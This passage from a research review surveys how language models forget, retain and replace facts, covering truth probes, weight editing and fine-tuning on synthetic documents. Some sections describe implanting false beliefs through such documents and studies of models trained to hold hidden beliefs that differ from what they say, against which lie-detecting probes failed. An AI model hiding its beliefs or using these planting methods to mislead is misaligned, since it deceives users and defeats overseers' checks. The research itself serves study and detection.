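Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Doing the same for the original fact made no detectable difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). So whether a fact stays usable depends mostly on what the model learns afterwards.

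Varied examples may preserve old facts partly because they change the model less. Training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. They also tried forcing each LoRA update to use different directions from the earlier ones. This made little difference, but the updates hardly overlapped even without it (0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the method had little overlap to remove.

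### The sentence stays likely after the answers fail

For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence stating it. Some sentences are much less likely than others to begin with, so they put all of them on a common scale:

retained share = (log P now − log P originally) / (log P just after writing − log P originally)

A value of 0 means the sentence is as unlikely as it was before the fact was written into the model, and 1 means it is as likely as it was right after. The numerator is the sentence's familiarity.

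Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Zorvathine sentence has a log-probability of −40 in the original model, −10 just after the write, and −19.3 nineteen facts later. The retained share is then 20.7 / 30 = 0.69, which is a share of the gain in log-probability, not of the peak probability. With natural logarithms, the sentence is now about 11,000 times less likely than at its peak, though still almost a billion times more likely than in the original model.

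The real median was also 0.69 among facts that the model seemed to have lost completely. After the twentieth write with repeated statements, the model failed every question under strict grading in 54 of 57 cases (19 earlier facts in each of three runs). With varied examples, it failed every question in only three cases, too few for a comparison.

Of the 327 incorrect responses in the 54 cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact written later in the sequence. O'Neill and colleagues at one point describe these responses as giving the newest fact, but their detailed count includes any later fact. The incorrect responses usually didn't revert to what the model had learned about metals before the experiment. How recently a fact was written seems to have determined much of the model's output, while the earlier sentences remained far more familiar to the model than they had been at the start.

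This is good evidence that familiarity can outlast usable recall, but weaker evidence that the fact itself survives. A sentence's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, including those that spell "Zorvathine" and the phrase "is a metal that". Suppose that 20 of the 30 units gained in the example came from the name and phrasing, and 10 from the claim that *cooling* melts the metal. A model that kept all 20 units from the name and phrasing but only 0.7 units from the claim would also have a retained share of 0.69, even though it had lost almost all of the claim. Comparing the sentence with one that says "heated above" would distinguish memory of the claim from memory of the name and phrasing. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a single statement per fact and do not show that the lost answers can be recovered.

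The writes also damaged the model more generally. After twenty writes with varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the written facts back in the prompt, its strict accuracy was 77.4%, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer such questions. But these checks were on the model trained with varied examples, and nearly all the complete failures came from training on repeated statements, which had moved the weights further and may have done more damage.

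For superseded facts, the main limitation is that the twenty facts were about different things. No later sentence gave Zorvathine a different melting point, so the training never pushed directly against the old answer. The researchers also didn't ask the model to judge a proposed answer, so we don't know whether it would have accepted the Zorvathine sentence as true after failing to produce it, as Davidson and colleagues' models accepted old cures.

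### Hidden for a while, then lost

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that an apparently forgotten fact can still be present, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly published model with about a billion weights, on new facts about invented people, and tracked old facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as the model learned the new facts, although no old fact reappeared in the training text, and finally declined slowly.

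The researchers also restored most of the recall lost in the collapse by editing the weights directly. For every weight matrix, they computed the total change that fine-tuning had made and subtracted the strongest direction in that change (its top singular component). Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simple memory model. Because the new facts resemble one another, early training shifts the internal states for all facts, old and new, in a shared direction towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, so they become readable again once this shift is removed. Separate changes to individual facts build up more slowly, and removing the shared shift does not undo them.

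A shared push of this kind would explain why later facts turned up in the answers about Zorvathine and the other items. However, Palit and colleagues did not test writing facts one at a time, and their only pretrained model was OLMo. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at their manufacturer, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own, although subtracting the strongest direction still restored most of it.

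Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The networks quickly stopped producing the missing rules, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time until the rules disappeared from the output grew as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as expected if every step pushes the same way. The time until the internal representations decayed grew as 1/η², which fits a slow build-up of random fluctuations. If these relations hold over a wide enough range, a learning rate ten times lower delays the first change tenfold and the second a hundredfold. An updating experiment with a low learning rate could then stop long after the old answer has disappeared from the output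 but long before its internal representation has decayed. This extrapolates from grammar to facts, and a single invented fact may be much easier to lose than a grammar rule, which shapes a huge number of sentences.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

Researchers had worried that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might make a model invent answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first carefully controlled test. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

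The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A linear fit summarised the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning all the known examples and none of the unknown ones gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers accuracy to 36.4%.

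Accuracy fell most when all the training facts were unknown, from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in its existing knowledge. They tested only one model, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found the effect in long-form answers and instruction data too.

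Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in newer models, where it was about 15 points, but argue for a different cause. They taught a model which country each invented place belonged to. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by up to 39 points for the blended names and by at most 4 for the identifiers, although the model learned both sets completely.

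A general habit of baseless answering should have appeared in both cases. Names with one or two random pieces caused intermediate amounts of forgetting, in the order of their internal similarity to real cities. This graded result fits interference between similar facts better than a habit learned only for odd-looking identifiers. Penalizing the model for departing from an earlier copy's predictions reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts.

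Kaplan and colleagues describe the interference with a formula. When a model takes a training step on a new fact with answer a, the logit of any answer y to a question about another subject changes by approximately

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ρ

The vectors u are the directions the network uses to read out each answer, and ū is their average, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets denote an inner product, and ρ measures how much the internal representations of the two subjects overlap. Learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about Milan because ρ is large for this pair.

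The formula also applies to replaced facts, which Kaplan and colleagues did not study. When the new fact has the same subject as the old one, ρ takes its maximum value of 1 (for representations of unit length). If the readout directions are also perpendicular and of unit length, the old answer's logit changes by −η P(old). This change shrinks as P(old) falls, as in the toy model. A replacement therefore weakens the old fact more than anything in O'Neill and colleagues' sequence does, but may still stop short of erasing it.

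### When a new fact leaks into other answers

Training a model on a fact can also raise the probability of that fact's answer in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming, after the effect in psychology, in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. They wrote 1,320 short texts with a language model's help, each containing one of twelve keywords, and inserted one text at a time into a model's ordinary training. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water and of human skin.

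The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100. The best predictor of the score was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Keywords below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more probable ones caused little. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern.

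Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the leak without losing the fact. Rewriting the texts to make the keyword less surprising cut the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about half in two other models. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes cut the median score by 96% in PaLM 2.

Priming is another reason why naming the new answer proves little. Fine-tuning a model on sentences about Chancellor Merz may make it more likely to say "Merz" after any question about a German office. Asking it who the finance minister is would expose this. Davidson and colleagues used control questions as a similar test for verification and found almost no leak.

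Part of the cause may be weaker attention to what the question is about. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies in which one kind of fact, such as each person's university subject, was all new. Accuracy on facts of that kind that the models had already learned fell by more than half, and the models' middle and later layers gave less attention to the person's name. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when the meaning was different. Adding a little familiar material near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues' repeated statements may have encouraged this sort of confusion, because they all came in the same two formats.

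Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* that invented facts could last for more than 10,000 training steps after the model had last seen them. Forgetting was much faster in the twenty-fact experiment, where only 456 steps followed O'Neill and colleagues' first fact (nineteen later writes of 24 steps each). These results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study measured whether the model could still predict keywords within the original passage, which is closer to the likelihood measure than to answering new questions. The later training in that study also used a varied set of instructions, which the crossed experiment suggests causes much less forgetting of old facts.

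The long-lasting facts in that study contradicted common knowledge. Plausible statements with the same keywords faded much faster. Most superseded facts are plausible, as Scholz being chancellor was, so experiments with invented metals may exaggerate how long an ordinary old fact survives after only a few exposures. However, facts about a real chancellor have the advantage of appearing in a vast number of documents.

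## Training on false documents: does a model track truth or familiarity?

In the twenty-fact experiment, sentences stayed familiar to the model after it could no longer answer questions about them. This leaves open whether a language model stores anything besides familiarity. If it does, there should be statements that the model assigns high probability to but internally represents as false. Some negated sentences are examples. A harder test is to train a model on a falsehood until the falsehood is thoroughly familiar, then check whether the model still internally represents it as false.

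### Probable but false

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for an internal record of truth in three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words.

To find where in the network to look, they asked a model, at the end of a prompt, whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing some of the activations at the statement's last word and its full stop pushed the answer towards "TRUE", so the model seems to collect information about the whole statement there.

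Their probe is simpler than the logistic regression described earlier. They average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and take the difference as the direction of truth:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

probability that the statement is true = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation for a new statement minus the overall average. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid interference from another feature, which helps it classify statements but makes its direction less like the one the model uses.

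In most text, true statements are also more probable. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it was 0.95 for the Spanish translations and 0.85 for the cities. Adding "not" reversed the correlation, to −0.89 for the Spanish translations and −0.63 for the cities. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

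Marks and Tegmark also fitted a probe to probability, using non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The probe worked well on the unnegated Spanish statements but did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability do not match. By contrast, adding negated city statements to a truth probe's training data improved its classification of negated Spanish statements, which could not happen if the probe measured only how probable a sentence was.

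The probes also transferred well between topics. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording alone could reveal the answers. A classifier given only the words scored 0.49 on this transfer, compared with 0.97 for the probes.

Probes did worse on the same check for a transfer that looks easier. When fitted to "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", they scored only 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.07 means the probe was nearly always wrong, as it would be if it detected whether the first number was larger rather than whether the statement was true. Fitting the probe to both kinds of comparison removes this shortcut, so Marks and Tegmark recommend using statements together with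 their opposites.

They then tested whether the models use the direction. They added θ to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's true-or-false judgment moved. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model called a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements true and 0.97 for making true ones false. The direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

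However, the mass-mean direction from the *probability* data scored 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. They ran these interventions on the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide. Their evidence that models represent truth and probability separately therefore comes mainly from classification. Repeating the interventions on negated statements would show whether the models also use them separately.

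### Why predicting text might reward a record of truth

The training loss has no term for truth, so it is not obvious why a model would learn a direction that tracks it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that such a direction helps the model predict text, because true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

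They tested the idea in a very small transformer. Each training text consists of a subject, its answer, another subject and its answer. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct answers, but ignores the first pair when predicting the last token, has to hedge. Its best strategy is to give the correct answer a probability of about ρ. This costs it −log ρ on the true texts and −log(1 − ρ) on the false ones, compared with a model that has worked out which kind of text it is reading. With many possible answers, the average saving is

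H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.693 when half the texts are true and only 0.056 when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network learned to separate true texts from false ones. It memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could not tell the two kinds of text apart until about 7,500. Somewhat larger transformers trained on ordinary English sentences, arranged in the same way, also memorised first and separated true from false later.

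The mechanism compares the answer in the text with the one the network has memorised. When the network reads "France", it adds a component for "Paris" to its internal state, and when it reads "Paris", it subtracts one. The two largely cancel if the text pairs France with Paris, but not if it pairs France with Rome, which leaves a longer state vector. The network then rescales every state to the same length. This enlarges the other components of the shorter vector, so the next prediction is more confident after a true pair. It also puts true and false pairs on different sides of a plane, so a linear probe can separate them.

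A truth signal built like this depends on what the model has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their small model means the answer that is frequent in training. In the earlier example with 900 sentences naming Scholz and 100 naming Merz, the mechanism would presumably treat Scholz as the true answer. After a complete update to Merz, it would mark both Scholz and Söder as mismatches, because the network memorises one answer per subject and cannot record that Scholz used to be right.

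The evidence from real text is weaker than the mathematics. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Pairs of events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article *presents* an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event, so the clustering may reflect denials rather than errors.

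The test on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The correct ending of a factual statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction from false to true tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading sentences. So the model adjusts its predictions to the reliability of what it has just read, but this doesn't show that it learned to do so the way the small network did.

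The co-occurrence argument also suggests how a model might learn to represent supersession, which Ravfogel and colleagues did not study. Outdated statements appear alongside other outdated statements from the same period. A page that calls Scholz the chancellor probably also calls Joe Biden the president, while a page that calls Söder the chancellor gives no such clue. These accompanying statements help the model date a passage, which lowers the loss, as in the earlier chancellor example. The resulting signal would track recency, so a probe for truth might not find it.

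### Negation, personas and hidden beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated science statements. Negation also lowered their accuracy on statements about companies, from 72% to 56% at the last layer.

*Truth is universal*, by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, answers this particular objection. They found that two directions are involved, and their classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Their model of an activation a is

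a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G carries truth in general, while t_P reverses under negation.

The formula explains how a probe can do worse than guessing. A probe fitted only to plain statements finds the direction t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer than t_G. The probe then tends to score false negated statements above true ones. Fitting to both kinds of statement isolates t_G. *Social Priors* (2026) used this method on Qwen3-32B and found a direction that ranked every true test statement above every false one, both among plain statements and among negated ones.

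The more basic objection, that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth, remains unanswered. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using uncontroversial statements.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, had three models speak as characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 of the responses, and many failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that differed from what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie.

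*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe for truth can fail even when truth is still linearly recoverable from the activations. This can happen when the true answer is always the one the prompt prescribes in the data used to fit the probe, because the fitting procedure then cannot distinguish being true from being prescribed.

One result is more relevant to outdated statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied models playing people from the past, and fitted a probe to separate false claims that people of the era believed from other false claims. This probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. Past beliefs differ from superseded facts because many were never true. But the result suggests that a model can represent what people accepted at a given time separately from what is true, and that a study fitting only a truth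 probe would miss that representation.

### Implanting a false claim

All these probes examine knowledge that models picked up from ordinary text. Synthetic document fine-tuning lets researchers control what the text says. They choose a false claim, describe a world in which it is true, and have a language model generate thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tune a model on the documents.

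Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with two cheaper methods. One was to assert the claim in the prompt, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and kept the best. The other was AlphaEdit, a form of weight editing, which changes selected weights directly. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of four kinds:

- Events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
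- Events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, they fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every synthetic document began with the same marker, which was included in the model's input but left out of the training loss. When trained without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the claim in answers to unrelated questions, much as "vermilion" appeared in other answers in the priming experiments.

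Slocum and colleagues tested how widely models applied a false claim by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the false claims in such tasks, but the edited models mostly did not.

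To test how firmly the models held the false claim, the researchers told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Reasoning for longer didn't do much to correct the error. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about baking a cake, it recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

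*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later combined prompting with training on synthetic documents. It fine-tuned models on documents that each followed a prompt listing the facts they assumed, so that a new prompt could then install a new claim. This worked better than plain prompting, but the claims held up less well when challenged than claims trained into the weights through documents.

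Slocum and colleagues then trained truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified both the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and document training each met this standard for most of the non-egregious claims.

This looks like the opposite of the multi-verse state, in which models accept the old answer along with the new one. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Davidson and colleagues used short sentences that never mentioned a rival answer, and some of their relations allowed two answers. Slocum and colleagues used documents that describe a whole world, with reasons and consequences, in which the original fact doesn't fit. They also applied their probe to answers to multiple-choice questions, which offer the two versions as alternatives. This is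 closer to a relative choice than to an absolute judgement, in the terms of the earlier toy model. An obvious next experiment is to apply such a probe to a model in the multi-verse state, which nobody has done yet.

A stricter test gave a more mixed result. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They fitted probes to distinguish true from false in 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents or which the model had learned last.

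The probes detected most of the false claims, including the subtle technical ones. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. These claims about events most resemble ordinary news, so this kind of probe may fail to distinguish a plausible false news item implanted by documents from genuine knowledge.

Where the stricter probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. When the researchers split one of the probes into more interpretable features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

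### What else shifts during training on false facts

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum study, examined how training on false documents affects the rest of a model's knowledge. It fitted mass-mean probes to Spanish translations and their negations, then fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three false claims: incorrect baking instructions, the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Before and after training, it measured the probe's average score for simple true statements ("The Great Wall of China is in China") and simple false ones ("Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games").

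The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Fine-tuning text | True statements | False statements | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Travel bookings | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Helpful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
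| False claim about arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The study concludes that training on false facts in particular makes truth harder to separate from falsehood. One reason to doubt this is that training on ordinary maths problems reduced the difference by 0.13, more than training on the false baking instructions did. The synthetic documents also differ from the travel and assistant conversations in genre as well as in truth, and the study has no control that uses synthetic documents about something true.

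The damage also differed between the two models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores for true statements fell while scores for false ones stayed near zero. In the 3-billion-parameter model, true statements kept their scores, but scores for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's score for the implanted claim about baking rose from 0.09 to 0.47, and its score for the one about arithmetic rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The claim that astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024 already scored 0.85 before the model was trained on any documents about it. The model had no particular evidence for this discovery, but such discoveries do happen, so a high score from this probe may simply mean that a statement sounds plausible.

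The change did not always extend to related statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, statements that should have become more likely, such as that schools had updated their science curricula, became slightly less likely for the claims about baking and the dwarf planet. They became more likely only for the claim about arithmetic. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they became more likely for all three claims, but statements unrelated to the claims also changed. These results are only suggestive because each group had 20 statements and the models were fairly small.

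### If repetition can make a claim look true

Training on 40,000 documents can thus make a probe classify a false claim as true. The probe may still be measuring truth as the model represents it, rather than familiarity. A model learns about the world almost entirely from text, so even a good internal record of truth would follow the text when the text was wrong. Similarly, a person who read 40,000 consistent documents about baking, and had no way to test them, would come to believe them. Hardly anyone had proposed that models keep a record of the facts that is independent of their training data, but the experiments do rule that out.

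Other evidence suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. The egregious claims appeared in as many training documents as the others, yet the models held them less firmly and the probe often still classified them as false. Asserting a claim in the prompt made the probe classify it as true without any training, and so without changing its familiarity as defined here. Negated statements show that truth and familiarity can also differ in ordinary knowledge.

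Familiarity could still explain some of these results. The inverse square law appears in far more pretraining text than Dustin Johnson's career does, so the inverse cube law may still be less familiar than the inverse square law after 40,000 documents. The prompt also makes the claim more probable in that context. Both results fit if what matters is how probable a claim is relative to the alternatives.

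To test whether a probe measures familiarity or truth, researchers could train one model on a single repeated sentence and another on varied documents, raising the log-probability of the same false claim by the same amount in both. If the probe measures relative familiarity, the claim should score about equally in the two models. If it measures something closer to accepted fact, the varied documents should have a larger effect. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents made claims generalise better than paraphrases did, but that result is about the models' behaviour. A third model could be trained on documents that repeatedly deny the claim, which would make its wording familiar without giving the model any reason to accept it.

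As noted earlier, a two-way probe also does not distinguish expired statements from those that were never true. Slocum and colleagues' documents did not present the original fact as something that used to be true, so their results do not show whether a model could learn to mark it as expired.

### Tags that mark a source as reliable

Models may also take a claim's source into account. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with tags made of random letters, which meant nothing to the model beforehand.

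The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The first stage mixed definitions of the aliases with questions and answers about them. Each definition had one of two tags, one used only for correct definitions and the other only for false ones. For example, a correct definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, and in a separate text the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If a false definition said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates.

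The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a tag the model had not seen before. When the researchers later asked about these aliases, the model did better on those defined with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one. The training loss in the second stage was practically the same for all the definitions, so nothing in that stage rewarded the difference. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text.

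The effect depended on how well the tag predicted reliability. When each tag accompanied correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the tags predicted reliability 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than whether the particular definition agreed with the answers. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and weakened when each training step averaged over more examples.

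It was also small, and the training data was artificial. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with definitions that had the new tag than with those that had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages.

Developers might be able to use a tag to mean "outdated", but this is an inference from these results, since the experiment had no facts that changed. If a tag consistently marked statements that other training text had replaced, a model might learn to rely less on them when answering questions about the present. But copying the experiment exactly would teach the model to absorb tagged statements weakly. That is appropriate for an unreliable definition, but a model should absorb "Scholz is the chancellor" fully and use it for questions about 2023. The first stage would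 therefore need questions about the past, which the tagged statements answer correctly, as well as questions about the present, which they do not.

The position of the tag probably matters too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted probes to the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias, to test whether the probes could recover which tag the alias's definition had carried. They could when the alias came before the tag, but not when the tag came first, as in the main experiment. A plausible reason is that next-token training makes a model predict the tag from the alias when the alias comes first, so it has to store the two together. Predicting a tag that comes first doesn't require knowing anything about the alias.

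By the same reasoning, an "OUTDATED" label at the top of a page could affect how strongly the model learns the sentence "Scholz is the chancellor" without teaching it that the fact has expired. The phrase "Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor" would be more useful, because the model has to predict "former" after seeing his name.

Plain words may not be enough either. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model made more use of the "is" definitions when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. An explicit "is no longer" might likewise affect answers to some kinds of questions but not others.

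A tag also has to be present when the model is trained on the statement. Articles from 2022 that called Scholz the chancellor were correct at the time, so nobody could have marked them as outdated. Developers could tag the old articles later and train on them again, but this would also make the old answer more familiar. Whether the tag would outweigh the added familiarity is an open question.

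## Editing a single fact in the weights

Slocum and colleagues edited weights using knowledge editing, a family of methods that give a model a new answer for a chosen fact. Their edited models mostly failed to apply the false claims, but these methods are still useful here because the classic one is a single formula that shows exactly what happens to the old answer.

### Where a fact seems to be stored

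The formula comes from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores its facts. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and an MLP, a small network inside the layer, adds the result of processing that token separately.

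Meng and colleagues ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which made the correct answer, "Seattle", much less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored some of the activations from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a run of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered 6.6 of these points, while restoring attention there recovered only 1.6.

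They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored properties of the subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

### The formula

ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of activations that enters the matrix at the subject's last token, and the value is what comes out, v = Wk. To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues look for a new matrix Ŵ that returns the value v\* for the subject's key k\* and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. In symbols, they minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*, where the columns of K and V are the existing keys and values. The solution is

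Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over the subject's name after 50 short random texts.
- v\* is the new value. A gradient search finds a vector that makes the new answer likely when placed in the layer's output, while leaving the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" nearly unchanged.
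- C = KKᵀ records which directions the keys of ordinary text use, estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys share.
- Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between the new value and the one the layer returns now.
- The superscript T turns a column into a row. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*. The old answer appears in the formula only as part of Wk\*, which the edit subtracts.

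Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original in 100% of cases for the edited prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. For related subjects that share the original answer, that answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The first two tests require the original answer to become less probable than the new one. That suits a fact like Pierre Curie's profession, but the tests don't measure whether a model still names a former chancellor when asked about his own term.

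ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The chancellor of Germany is" does not change what follows "Olaf Scholz is the chancellor of", because the second prompt has a different subject and so a different key. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying storage, editing a single fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and handles many facts at once. AlphaEdit, another successor, restricts the change so that it interferes less with facts the model should keep. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which edits that succeeded on the edited prompt did worse on natural questions, in free-form answers and after further edits.

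### An edit in two dimensions

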